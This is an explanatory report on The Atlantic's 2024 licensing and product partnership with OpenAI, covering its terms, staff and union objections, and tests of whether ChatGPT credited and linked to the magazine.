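# The Atlantic's 2024 Partnership with OpenAI

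## What The Atlantic and OpenAI agreed in May 2024

The Atlantic is a US magazine of politics, culture and ideas, founded in 1857. On 29 May 2024 it announced a "content and product partnership" with OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The agreement let OpenAI use the magazine's articles in exchange for money, access to OpenAI's technology and some say in how ChatGPT displays news. Vox Media, the publisher of The Verge and New York Magazine, announced a similar agreement the same day.

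Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs, owns The Atlantic through her company Emerson Collective. In September 2024 a rival, Harper's Magazine (2024), alluded to that connection by printing The Atlantic's logo on its cover beneath those of Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive who made the OpenAI deal, edited the technology magazine Wired before he took over the business side of The Atlantic in 2021. He also sits on the board of an AI company, ProRata.AI. He has no part in choosing The Atlantic's stories. When he signed with OpenAI, The Atlantic had more than a million subscriptions and had recently returned to profit.

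### How an AI company uses an article

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes by predicting one word after another. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which engineers set by training the model on an enormous body of text. During training, the model predicts each next word, and the weights are shifted slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. After many of these corrections, the model can write about tax law or the French Revolution without looking anything up. Each article in the training text shifts the weights a little, but the model does not store the articles as files or keep a record of which text caused which shift. An answer that comes from training alone therefore has no dependable source to name.

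Live retrieval happens later, when a user asks a question. The software searches for relevant pages, fetches them and passes their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. Thompson's engineers were building a search tool of this kind for The Atlantic in 2024. He described one common method, in which a model expands the reader's short query to about 500 words and the longer text is then compared with the database. Because the system has a record of the pages it fetched, it can name and link to them. Attribution (naming the publication, with a working link to the article) and referral traffic (the visits that come through such links) depend on retrieval.

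Charlie Warzel, a writer at The Atlantic, spoke to executives at several companies that had negotiated with OpenAI. He came away thinking that OpenAI cared far less about training data than about real-time access to news sites for its coming search tools, according to a June 2024 passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024).

For either purpose, a program called a crawler has to collect the pages. A website can ask crawlers to stay out by listing them in a public file, robots.txt, but a crawler's operator can ignore the request. Refusing crawlers can also hurt a publisher. Thompson complained that a publisher can only partly block Google's crawlers, which gives Google far more leverage over publishers than OpenAI has.

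A content licence is a contract that lets an AI company use a publisher's articles for stated purposes and a stated time. According to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), the licences that news publishers have signed commonly let the AI company use articles as reference points for users' questions and give the publisher the technology to build its own products.

A company might pay for pages that its crawler can take for free because US copyright law had not settled, when The Atlantic signed, whether training AI on them was fair use. Nilay Patel, a former copyright lawyer who edits The Verge, called the question a coin flip in July 2024. Fair use permits some copying without permission, and judges decide it on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Licences bear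 on the fourth factor. If publishers regularly sell the right to train on their work, a company that trains without paying is plausibly depriving them of a sale. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that deals like The Atlantic's help establish what that right is worth.

### What the companies announced

The Atlantic (2024) described itself in its press release as a "premium news source within OpenAI". Users would be able to find its articles in ChatGPT and other OpenAI products, and answers that drew on the magazine would credit it and link to the full article on its site. The Atlantic would also help shape how news appears in OpenAI's future "real-time discovery products", which meant a search engine that did not yet exist.

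According to the release, The Atlantic's product team would also have "privileged access" to OpenAI's tools, and in return would give feedback and share what it learned about using them for news. The team was already developing an experimental website, Atlantic Labs, where it would use technology from OpenAI and other companies to try out new features for readers.

OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024) reproduces the same text almost word for word, under a note that The Atlantic published it first, but it lacks a parenthesis that follows the description of Labs in The Atlantic's version. There, The Atlantic explains that the site will not involve the editorial team, that it is a sandbox for product and technology staff, and that AI is not being used to create the magazine's journalism. OpenAI may have cut the passage because it would not interest its own readers,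 or The Atlantic may have added it after OpenAI copied the text. Either way, the reassurance was for the magazine's audience and staff.

Neither version mentions training, which reporters revealed the same day. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* reported that both publishers had signed multi-year agreements allowing OpenAI to train its models on their archives and use their current articles to answer questions. The Verge's *Vox Media and The Atlantic sign content deals with OpenAI* confirmed that both deals allowed training. Someone who read only the press release would have thought the partnership was about links and software, and would have missed the permission to train, whose effects are the hardest to reverse.

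### What Thompson added in July

Thompson gave the fullest account of the terms six weeks later, on 11 July 2024, as Patel's guest on the podcast Decoder. The transcript, The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024), is still the main source for the contract's contents, though it is one party's description and outsiders have not seen the contract itself.

Thompson said the training licence lasted two years. During that time OpenAI could train its base models on Atlantic stories, and The Atlantic had "some controls" over what those models could give to users. He did not describe the controls, which might limit how much of an article ChatGPT may quote or might be something weaker. Even so, his account is hard to reconcile with the complaint in Harper's that ChatGPT now had "unfettered" access to the magazine, because the access had an end date and, if Thompson was right,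 some conditions.

OpenAI also gave The Atlantic prepaid credits for using its models in tools that the magazine's engineers were building. OpenAI's engineers might also help, but that was not settled. The first tool was a Chrome extension that shows people reading other websites what The Atlantic has published on the same subject. The Labs site that would host such experiments had still not opened in July. Thompson sounded more excited about the AI search tool. It was then a demo with one engineer working on it, and he did not know whether readers would ever see it.

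At the time, ChatGPT had a browsing mode that could link to Atlantic stories, and OpenAI had told the magazine that it would build a proper search product. The Atlantic agreed to be included before anyone could see how the product would treat publishers. In a January 2025 statement quoted by the marketing firm Foundation, OpenAI named The Atlantic and Vox Media among the partners whose summaries and excerpts ChatGPT search displayed, with citations and links.

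The last term Thompson described was a line of communication with OpenAI. When his staff noticed something wrong with the way ChatGPT linked to media sites, they could report it and, he said, "those things get fixed." This is the practical side of the promise that The Atlantic would help shape how news is displayed. Thompson did not mention any power to require fixes or any deadline for OpenAI to make them.

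### The two-year limit and the promise to delete

Patel objected that OpenAI could pay for two years, train its models and stop paying, while the models kept the benefit for good. Thompson replied that the contract required OpenAI to destroy its copy of The Atlantic's data. OpenAI could use the data to train any model it built in the two years after signing, but would no longer have it by the time of GPT-6 unless the two sides made another deal. The clause would also give The Atlantic something to sell when they next negotiated.

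The promise has some value, but deleting the archive would not undo training that had already happened. If OpenAI trained a model in 2025 on a collection that included the Atlantic archive, then deleted the archive in 2026, the text would be gone from its storage but the model's weights would not change. To reliably remove what the archive contributed to them, OpenAI would have to retrain the model from scratch without it, and Thompson did not claim that the company had agreed to do so. OpenAI could keep selling the 2025 model for as long as customers wanted it. The clause also did not cover models from before the deal, which by Thompson's account OpenAI had already trained on scraped articles without permission or payment.

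The protection therefore depends on how OpenAI trains later models. Thompson said that OpenAI trains each new model on entirely new data. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because developers commonly reuse much of their old training data. But a company that trains a new model from scratch does not have to start from the old weights, so a text left out of the new training data has no direct influence on the new model. Old models also lose their value as better ones replace them. If OpenAI kept its word, the magazine's contribution would fade from its products within a few years.

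GPT-6 models now exist. The writer Ben Thompson (2026) discussed one of them, GPT-6 Astra, with Brockman in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in early September, about three months after the two years ended. Large models take months to build, so OpenAI may have done part of the work on GPT-6 while it still had permission to train on Atlantic articles. If so, Nicholas Thompson's statements conflict. He said OpenAI could use the data for any model built within the two years, which might allow Atlantic articles in GPT-6, but he also said GPT-6 would not have them. He was speaking in 2024 and probably used the name as shorthand for whatever came after the contract. Only the wording of the clause could settle which reading is right.

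Outsiders have no good way to check. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, as Patel remarked at the time. Questioning the model proves little, because its knowledge of an Atlantic article could have come from quotations, summaries or pirated copies on other sites, or from a live search. It could also have come from text written by an older model. Developers increasingly train on such synthetic data, which Thompson observed may derive from human originals. The Atlantic may have negotiated a right to inspect OpenAI's records, but neither side has disclosed one.

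### After May 2026

The two years, counted from the announcement, ended in late May 2026. Neither company appears to have announced a renewal, a change of terms or an end to the agreement. In September 2026 the media journalist Peter Kafka interviewed Thompson on his podcast, in *The Atlantic's CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*, about what the deal "has and hasn't delivered", among other things. That interview is the first place to look for what happened after the two years, though Kafka's description of it is consistent with the contract either still being in force or having expired.

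Other publishers have been more open. Future (2026), a London-based publisher of specialist titles, announced on 3 December that it had renewed its partnership with OpenAI. The contrast may suggest that The Atlantic's deal lapsed, but the contract could also have been renewed without an announcement or replaced by a narrower one. Narrower terms would fit the market. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September, explained in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) why training is becoming less common in them.

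Links to The Atlantic in ChatGPT are not evidence either way. OpenAI said in January 2025 that its search can feature any publication that chooses to take part, so the magazine could appear there without a contract.

### The Vox Media deal

Vox Media sold access to a wider range of work. Its statement, which OpenAI republished as *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), lists Vox, The Verge, Eater, New York Magazine, The Cut, Vulture and SB Nation, so the licence covered restaurants and sports as well as politics and culture. Vox Media was also a little more open about training. It said OpenAI would "enhance its technology" with the company's archives, which an attentive reader could take to mean training. In return, its titles would receive "brand attribution and audience referrals" from ChatGPT.

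The two publishers differed most in how they planned to use OpenAI's technology. The Atlantic planned experiments for readers on a separate site, while Vox Media had commercial uses ready. One was in Forte, the platform it launched in 2019 to target ads using data from its own readers. OpenAI's models were to help advertisers adjust their ads and pick out groups of readers more precisely. Another was the Gift Scout, a shopping tool from Vox Media's recommendation site, The Strategist. The tool matches shoppers' requests with gifts the site has endorsed. Vox Media classed it as affiliate commerce, in which a publisher earns a commission on what readers buy.

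Even people close to the two contracts are unsure how closely they match. Patel, who works for Vox Media, suspected that all such deals were much alike, but knew little about his own company's terms because it separates its journalists from its business staff. Thompson had not compared terms with Jim Bankoff, Vox Media's chief executive, because antitrust law forbids them to negotiate together.

### What remains secret

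Thompson told Patel that a negotiation like this one involves about twenty important terms. Perhaps half of them are public, through his comments and the press releases. The public does not know, for example, whether The Atlantic gave up the right to sue over articles OpenAI had copied before the deal, or what happens if either side breaks the contract.

The price is the largest gap in what is publicly known about the deal. Thompson declined to disclose it, citing a non-disclosure agreement, and called it "a fair exchange in value". He did say that the money was material to The Atlantic's revenue in 2024 and 2025, and that nobody should extrapolate it to 2026. He also described a rough calculation behind the price, which estimated how much of OpenAI's value came from quality journalism and then what share publishers should get. He said the result was close to what the two sides agreed, though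 it varied a great deal with the weight given to each factor, but he gave none of the numbers. The value of the usage credits and the split between credits and cash are also unknown.

He said ChatGPT was already sending readers to the site, but OpenAI had not guaranteed any traffic. It had promised The Atlantic a link, which ChatGPT's users could choose whether to follow.

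## Why management signed and why journalists objected

Thompson accepted a deal with no traffic guarantee because he expected AI search to take readers from The Atlantic whether or not he signed. He gave The Verge four reasons for signing: revenue, a possible new source of readers, help with building products, and a chance to influence how AI develops. He considered the potential readers more important than the revenue, which he did not count on after 2025. He said AI might turn out well or badly for journalism, but he thought a good outcome was more likely if The Atlantic took part.

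### The searches a chatbot would absorb

Thompson said in January 2025, in the Tech Stuff podcast episode *The Story*, that search engines bring The Atlantic more readers than any other source. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click through to a website. When ChatGPT came out, Thompson's staff tried to estimate the damage.

The staff used Google Search Console, a tool that shows a site's owner which searches lead people to its pages. They took the 100 most common queries and a random sample of rarer ones, down to the 100,000th most common, and asked whether each would disappear if a perfect chatbot existed. People who searched for "what is the meaning of life" used to land on an Atlantic article by Arthur Brooks, and a chatbot could satisfy most of them, but people who searched for "The Atlantic" wanted the magazine itself. The staff estimated that losing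 the queries a chatbot could answer would reduce traffic much more steeply than subscriptions.

The magazine could lose a much larger share of its Google traffic than of the subscriptions that traffic brings in. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that general questions bring in 80 of every 100 visitors from Google but only 20 of every 100 new subscribers from Google, because most of those visitors read one article and leave. If readers took all their general questions to chatbots instead, the magazine would lose 80 percent of its Google traffic but 20 percent of the subscriptions that start there. Thompson did not give the real percentages.

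The analysis probably understates the long-term loss to subscriptions, because someone who searches for the magazine by name may have first found it years earlier through a general question. Thompson acknowledged that a fall in traffic would eventually hurt subscriptions as well as advertising, and that writers might be less keen to write for a smaller audience.

Even so, the finding explains why Thompson could treat the deal as a hedge. Subscriptions already supplied most of The Atlantic's revenue, so the magazine could survive a collapse in search traffic, but it was only modestly profitable and the loss would hurt. If AI search stayed poor, Google would keep sending readers and OpenAI's money would be a bonus. If it became good, visits from Google would fall, and links in ChatGPT might replace some of them. Thompson was sure that all AI search products together would not match Google's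 current traffic within three years, but he hoped they would send some readers.

The Atlantic had 1.6 million subscribers by September 2026, according to Kafka, up from just over a million when Thompson signed. This growth fits the prediction that subscriptions would hold up better than traffic, but it does not show that ChatGPT helped.

Thompson also wanted to influence AI search before its design was settled. He thought Facebook had made serious early mistakes with its News Feed, such as letting a fake publication run from Macedonia look just like an established one. In 2024, companies building AI search were still deciding how much of an article to show, how fully to summarize it, and how to link to it. He worried about products that would give a 900-word summary of a 901-word story. As a partner, The Atlantic could at least argue with OpenAI's engineers about these choices.

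### Lessin's case for refusing

Days before the announcement, The Atlantic published *Media Companies Are Making a Huge Mistake With AI* (2024), in which Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news site The Information, argued against such deals. She wrote that publishers had repeatedly changed their businesses to suit technology companies and been hurt by it. In 2011 she watched Rupert Murdoch launch The Daily, an iPad-inspired publication that closed the next year after reportedly spending $40 million. Publishers took Google's money to offer articles free through search, and found that this eroded their subscriptions. They made video shows for Facebook, which then cancelled them. The Wall Street Journal had recently laid off staff who worked on a YouTube program when Google's funding for it ran out.

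Lessin thought the AI deals were worse. Ten years earlier, technology companies were building products like Google News, and a publisher could plausibly believe that they wanted to bring people to the news. AI companies were building products that give a single answer so people don't have to browse, and she doubted that anyone would click on a footnote crediting the publisher. She also saw no sound way to set a price. Many publishers wanted a share of revenue proportional to their share of the training data, but they could never check the calculation. OpenAI had been offering publishers $1 million to $5 million a year. Lessin advised them to be patient, protect their archives and say no.

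Thompson replied to Lessin on Tech Stuff that The Atlantic wins subscribers mainly by advertising on Facebook. He said the right rule was "no stupid deals" and granted that people could still call this deal stupid. His example is a reason not to refuse all business with technology companies, but buying ads is not much like licensing an archive. The Atlantic can count the new subscribers an ad brings in and stop paying if there are too few, whereas licensing its archive helps improve a product that may replace visits to its own site, which was what worried Lessin.

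Thompson and Lessin agreed more than their exchange suggests. Thompson also assumed in the query analysis that chatbots would take a large share of visits. They disagreed about what refusing a deal would achieve. ChatGPT can discuss the meaning of life without The Atlantic's articles, so if the magazine had refused alone, it would have saved few visits and given up the deal's revenue. Lessin was advising the whole industry, and if most publishers had refused, OpenAI would have had trouble supplying reliable news. But antitrust law prevents publishers from bargaining together, so each would have had to hold out without knowing whether its rivals were about to sell.

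Waiting also risked a lower price. Thompson agreed to only two years because he thought court rulings or new laws might make training data more valuable by 2026. By January 2025 he acknowledged that reported prices had fallen substantially since May, and wondered whether he should have signed for five years. In spring 2026 a newsletter, *The Atlantic’s “Deal with the Devil” Carries a Warning for Every Leader*, quoted him as saying "Thank God we did that deal" and that he should have made one with every AI company. He has an interest in defending his decision, but if prices fell as he says, selling training rights in 2024 was better than waiting. The fall also supports Lessin's doubt that AI companies would become a lasting source of income for news.

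### The comparison with Facebook

Damon Beres, The Atlantic's technology editor, published *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI* (2024) on the day of the announcement. He compared the deal to one that publishers had made with Facebook, which in 2016 was paying them to use its new live video service. BuzzFeed used the service to show employees stretching rubber bands around a watermelon until it exploded. Facebook later lost interest in its news partnerships and ended them, and by May 2024 BuzzFeed's value had fallen from $1.7 billion in 2016 to roughly $100 million. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* reported that Bryan Walsh, an editorial director at Vox, drew a similar comparison when he criticized his own employer's deal.

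Thompson told Beres that the publishers who suffered were the ones that bet their whole business on Facebook. In a fuller answer to Patel, he compared a magazine to a river, with editors choosing and writing stories upstream and business staff looking for readers downstream. He said publishers were wrong to assume Facebook's money would last, but made a much worse mistake when they began to choose or edit stories to suit Facebook. The Atlantic, he said, would publish exactly the same stories in 2024 and 2025 as it would have without OpenAI.

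That is a good reply to the fear that OpenAI's money would change the magazine. But some of the damage Beres described, such as clickbait headlines and pages stuffed with search terms, came from Facebook and Google's control over access to readers rather than from payments. If ChatGPT became a major source of readers, editors could feel the same pressure with or without a contract. The Atlantic's best protection is probably that most of its revenue comes from subscribers.

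Beres also worried that a chatbot might attribute invented ideas to real journalists and that readers would not check. Anna Bross, who runs communications for The Atlantic, replied that the magazine had a direct line to OpenAI and that readers could follow a link to the original, though they could do so only if the links worked.

When Beres asked whether ChatGPT would give away articles that The Atlantic charges for, Bross said that OpenAI could not reproduce whole articles or lengthy excerpts, or display more than fair use allowed. This may be one of the controls on output that Thompson mentioned to Patel without describing. OpenAI therefore did not buy the right to show more of an article than it could already legally show for free. But the limit was unclear because courts had not settled how much a chatbot may summarize. A long summary that copied no sentences could satisfy a reader without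 breaching the contract.

### Editorial independence and disclosure

Harper's Magazine raised a different concern in September 2024, when it called The Atlantic "a tool of OpenAI". Harper's quoted the antitrust writer Barry Lynn, who argued that a news outlet that takes money from a technology company will hesitate to investigate that company. Lynn was writing about secret payments from Google and Facebook to outlets such as The New York Times and News Corp, and did not discuss The Atlantic, which announced its partnership publicly.

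The magazine's defence is that its editorial and business sides are separate. Beres told readers in his essay that the editorial team does not report to Thompson, who signed the deal, and that corporate partnerships have no influence on stories, "including this one". A June 2024 Atlantic article included a similar note that the editorial division is independent of the business division, which had announced the partnership. These notes alert readers to a possible conflict of interest, but readers cannot judge its size because they do not know how much OpenAI paid.

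The coverage offers some evidence that the separation held. Within a month of the deal, The Atlantic had published Beres's essay and Warzel's report on what OpenAI wanted from publishers. Nieman Lab also quoted a June 2024 article by the staff writer Matteo Wong, who suggested that a good chatbot and a good index of the web might be "fundamentally at odds". If so, OpenAI would struggle to give publishers the accurate credit it had promised them. Wong was still writing critically about the industry in August 2026, after the two years were over. That month he discussed his article "It May Be Time to Panic About AI" on the radio, in WNYC's *When AI Models Go Rogue*.

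Published criticism cannot fully answer Lynn, because nobody can list the stories an editor decided not to assign. But The Atlantic ran an essay calling the deal a devil's bargain on the day it was announced, which an editor who wanted to please OpenAI would be unlikely to do.

### What payment does not settle

Patel noticed that journalists seldom object when their employer licenses articles to Apple News or publishes on YouTube, even where the terms may be worse. He concluded that the anger was about more than money. Copyright law treats the dispute as economic, so a fair price would make up for OpenAI's unpaid use of articles. But many journalists also felt wronged because OpenAI had taken their work without asking, and feared that it would use the work to replace them, and paying their employer addresses neither concern.

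Thompson agreed. He said he felt violated when he learned that Meta had trained its Llama models on a pirated copy of his 2009 history of the Cold War, with the text chopped up and out of order. But he thought his job as chief executive was to put such feelings aside and do what was best for the magazine. He compared AI to a hurricane and said the sensible response was to prepare for it. Patel objected that people had excused social media companies in the same way. Thompson conceded that weather might be the wrong comparison, because publishers have some control over a technology in its early stages. Both his case for influencing OpenAI and the case for refusing to help it depend on that control.

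According to Thompson, one argument that did change some of his colleagues' minds was that the scraping had already happened. Copies of Atlantic articles were all over the web, and nobody could now produce an OpenAI model that contained no information from the magazine. This is a reason to doubt that refusing would have protected the archive, but it is a weaker reply to Lessin, who knew that OpenAI had already taken the articles and objected to publishers absolving it.

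### The union's demands and the contract

The Atlantic's union represents business and technology staff as well as journalists. On 30 May 2024, the day after the announcement, it complained that members had learned about the deal mostly from outside sources. Thompson had emailed the staff shortly before the press release, but when employees asked about the terms, the company referred them to other publications' reporting. In NewsGuild of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI* (2024), the union demanded that management disclose the terms and hold an all-hands meeting. It quoted Lessin's essay and asked why management believed this partnership would go better than the earlier ones.

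Unions at Vox Media had similar complaints. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Journalists Deeply Troubled by OpenAI's Content Deals With Vox, The Atlantic*, the Vox Media Union said the company had told its members about the deal "without warning". The union also objected to AI's environmental impact. New York Magazine's staff had proposed AI standards to Vox Media in March and were still waiting for a response when they heard about the deal, according to NewsGuild of New York's *New York Magazine Union Demands Transparency on Vox Media’s OpenAI Partnership* (2024).

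The licences did not themselves change anyone's job. Axios noted at the time that such deals generally left the structure of newsrooms unchanged. But The Atlantic's staff had been bargaining since 2022 for their first labour contract, and the partnership made AI a more urgent part of those talks.

On 1 August nearly 60 Atlantic journalists, led by some of the magazine's best-known writers, gave a letter to Thompson and the editor in chief, Jeffrey Goldberg. According to the NewsGuild of New York's *We must have a voice in how AI affects our work* (2024), they accepted that AI might have a place at the magazine but wanted contract language to protect their jobs and their work. They were also still asking for details of the deal, and were annoyed that Thompson discussed it freely with reporters but refused to give them a full account. Thompson has since said he wishes he had introduced the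 deal differently.

The letter gave reasons for distrusting OpenAI in particular. According to Harrison Dupré, in *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI*, ChatGPT was inventing links to its partners' articles, and OpenAI had demanded reporters' notes and interview memos in its lawsuit with The New York Times. That demand was alarming to journalists who promise their sources confidentiality, however much OpenAI paid for articles.

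Bross replied that management agreed with the letter's general principles. Management had offered not to use AI to publish anything "without human review and editorial oversight", she told The Washington Post, whose report appears in Slashdot's *Journalists at 'The Atlantic' Demand Assurances Their Jobs Will Be Protected*. The union's negotiators said the company had flatly refused to promise not to replace employees with AI. Management's offer would still have allowed the company to replace several reporters with AI and have one editor review the articles.

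Around December 2024 the two sides reached tentative three-year agreements, which members still had to ratify. NewsGuild announced that editorial staff would oversee any use of AI for editorial work, and that the agreements would limit that use, set standards for disclosing it and ban deepfakes. Anyone in either unit who lost a job because of AI would get four extra weeks of severance pay. That clause implies that such layoffs can happen, whereas the New York Magazine union's tentative contract prohibited layoffs due solely to AI, according to MediaPost's *'New York Magazine' Signs Contract Deal, Prevents A Walkout*.

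The Atlantic's staff also won compensation for people whose articles become films or television shows. NewsGuild's list of highlights does not include a share of the money from licensing articles to AI companies or a say in whether the magazine signs another such deal.

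## Whether ChatGPT credited The Atlantic and sent it readers

The Atlantic's journalists had good reason to complain in August 2024 that ChatGPT invented links. Two months earlier, Nieman Lab had asked the chatbot for links to well-known investigations by OpenAI's partners. ChatGPT made up web addresses for at least ten publications, including The Atlantic, The Verge and Vox. Nieman Lab tested a version that predates ChatGPT's search product and no longer exists, but the results show that a chatbot can identify an article's publisher and still fail to link to the article.

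### Invented links in June 2024

One test concerned Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that many AI developers had used for training. ChatGPT correctly answered that Alex Reisner had broken the story in The Atlantic, but the link it gave led to a different technology story from the same month. The address had the right site section, year and month, and sensible keywords, but it contained "dataset" instead of "database" and ended in 675324 instead of 675363.

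A model can predict most of an Atlantic web address the way it predicts the next word of a sentence, because the section, date and keywords follow from what the article is about. The address also contains a number that does not follow from the subject, so a model that has not memorized it can only guess. The magazine's software probably assigns these numbers in sequence, which would explain why a slightly wrong number led to another story from September 2023.

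Live retrieval should solve this problem, since the software can copy the address of a page it has just fetched. Nieman Lab found that the links ChatGPT placed in parentheses when it browsed the web were right much more often than its other links. OpenAI would not explain how ChatGPT produced its links, but the pattern is consistent with it copying those addresses and predicting the others. Many of the accurate links, however, went to sites that had summarized a partner's investigation rather than to the partner.

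The Atlantic (2024) published its own test by Matteo Wong the same month. Wong asked ChatGPT when Donald Trump had called Americans who died at war "suckers" and "losers". It named The Atlantic as the source of the story but linked to Yahoo News, Military Times and a fact-checking site. When he asked about the leaked Supreme Court opinion on abortion, it mentioned Politico, which had published the leak, and linked to Wikipedia, Rutgers University, Yahoo News and Poynter. Wong noted that ordinary search had a similar weakness. In one Google search about the leak, Politico's article was not among the top ten links.

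In both tests, ChatGPT usually credited The Atlantic by name but often failed to link to it. A reader could therefore learn that The Atlantic broke a story but land on Yahoo News instead of the magazine's site.

OpenAI responded that it had not yet launched the citation features it had promised its partners. A spokeswoman told Nieman Lab that a version with proper attribution was "still in development". That is a fair defence against a charge of breaking the contract, though nothing in the press release suggested that readers would have to wait.

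### The Tow Center's test of ChatGPT search

ChatGPT search had launched by November 2024, and the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested it. According to CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), the researchers took quotations from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked ChatGPT to identify the sources. They used only quotations that Google or Bing could trace to the original article within the first three results. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right publisher, date and web address. ChatGPT's answers were correct for 47 of the 200 quotations and partly or wholly wrong for the other 153. Only seven responses indicated that ChatGPT might not have the answer.

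Only forty of the quotations came from publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search crawler, so blocking can't explain most of the errors. Even if ChatGPT got all forty wrong, it also got 113 of the other 160 wrong, or about 71 percent.

The Atlantic had a licensing deal and allowed all of OpenAI's crawlers, but CJR still names it, along with the New York Post, as a publication whose work ChatGPT frequently cited inaccurately or misrepresented. Ten quotations per publisher are too few to estimate how often this happened. If ChatGPT had fully identified three of a publisher's ten quotations, its true success rate with that publisher could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent. The results therefore cannot be used to rank publishers or establish whether partners did better than the rest, but they do show that a licence and open crawlers did not prevent errors. The overall result is more precise,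 since 47 successes out of 200 imply a success rate of roughly 18 to 30 percent for quotations like these.

OpenAI called this "an atypical test of our product" and complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data and methodology. The Tow Center said that before publication it had described the method and withheld only the data. OpenAI is right that few people use ChatGPT to trace a quotation. Someone who asks about a court ruling can get a good answer from many different articles, so the error rate for ordinary questions may have been much lower.

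But older search engines could already do the task the researchers set, and some of the errors would annoy any publisher. ChatGPT credited Time with a letter to the editor published in the Orlando Sentinel. For a New York Times article about whales, it cited a website that had plagiarized the whole piece.

The answers also changed from one attempt to the next. ChatGPT credited a Washington Post quotation to The New York Times, but when asked again it gave the correct article with a working link. The model's word choice is partly random, so a single test can make it look better or worse than it usually is. This may be why Wong got a dead link to Politico's story about the Supreme Court leak when Nieman Lab got a working one.

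### A 2026 test on fresh news

Chatbots had become much better at answering questions about the news by February 2026. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days with 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC stories published the same day. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 85 percent correctly, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percent on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, as they do with real users.

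These scores measure whether the answers were right, but a chatbot can give a right answer while linking to the wrong outlet. The causes of the errors are more relevant to The Atlantic. More than 70 percent of errors occurred because the chatbot retrieved the wrong source or failed to find relevant material. When it retrieved the correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer.

Search is therefore the step that matters most to a publisher, because ChatGPT can link reliably only to pages its search has found. Suzgun and colleagues chose the BBC partly because search tools index it well, and they expect worse results for less prominent outlets. A paywalled magazine might also be harder to search, although a licence giving OpenAI the full text could remove that obstacle.

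### Whether partners get more citations

Two studies from 2026 compared how often ChatGPT cites OpenAI's partners with how often it cites other publishers. Both came from companies that sell software to marketers, who want to know which publications will get a brand mentioned by chatbots.

The larger study is OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study*, published in August 2026. OtterlyAI monitors what AI search tools cite, and PressRanger helps public relations staff find journalists to pitch. They combined 129.3 million citations from June 2026 with a list of 91 licensing deals. ChatGPT cited news pages from OpenAI's partners an average of 10.2 times each, 48 percent more than the 6.9 times for pages from publishers without a deal. The averages leave out pages that ChatGPT never cited, so they don't measure an article's chance of being cited at all.

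A simple comparison like this has a selection problem. OpenAI mostly signed deals with large, well-known publishers that chatbots would probably cite often anyway, so partners could be cited more often even if the deals had no effect. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*, a March 2026 study of about 4 million citations from ChatGPT and Google's AI products, raised this objection. OpenAI's partners received 28.5 percent of ChatGPT's news citations, but they also owned seven of the ten most cited news sites in the whole study.

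BuzzStream, which sells software for pitching stories to the press, also argued that no one should expect the deals to affect citations, because the deals cover training and citations come from live search. The Atlantic's contract covers both, so this argument does not apply to it.

OtterlyAI and PressRanger tried to address the selection problem in two ways. They compared partners with unlicensed publishers that had a similar number of citations, and reported that the ChatGPT effect persisted. They also looked at publishers that had signed with OpenAI and no other AI company. These publishers' pages got 112 percent more citations than unlicensed publishers' pages on ChatGPT, and 45 percent more on the other platforms, where a deal with OpenAI should not matter. If the 45 percent reflects how much more chatbots in general cite these publishers, their pages still got about 46 percent more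 citations on ChatGPT than that would predict (2.12 divided by 1.45).

This is much better evidence than the headline figure, but the contracts may not be the cause. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed over 366,000 citations and found that models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity tended to cite different news outlets. OpenAI may have signed publishers that its search tools would have cited often even without a contract.

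Crawler access may also explain the gap. Some publishers without a deal, such as The New York Times, block OpenAI's crawlers, while partners generally have a reason to allow them. If access explains most of the gap, a publisher could get the same benefit without a deal by opening its site to the search crawler. Comparing citations to the same publishers before and after they signed would help separate these explanations, but the study covers only one month.

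Even a real advantage might be worth little to The Atlantic. Of the citations that went to licensed publishers, 58.8 percent were to best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews, and 5.1 percent were to dated news articles. The most cited pages included software reviews on TechRadar and insurance guides on Forbes Advisor. The Atlantic publishes little like this. Thompson said in Masters of Scale's *How to save a magazine* that he once tried to build a business there on commissions from book recommendations, and that it made $7,000 a year.

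### How many readers ChatGPT sends

*Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* (Buttle, 2025) reported data from TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI crawlers. By October 2025, publishers with OpenAI deals had a clickthrough rate from ChatGPT almost seven times that of publishers without them. The selection problem applies here too, since people may be more likely to click on a name they know. But Buttle also pointed to a direct cause of the higher rate, the large feature boxes that the deals gave partners in some of ChatGPT's answers.

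Several partners had told Buttle privately that visits from ChatGPT were growing. He said the traffic was still "a fraction" of what Google delivered, though for some publishers it was approaching "almost meaningful levels". Buttle wants publishers to take the deals seriously, yet even his description suggests that the numbers were small. This is consistent with Thompson's 2024 prediction that AI search would not match Google within three years.

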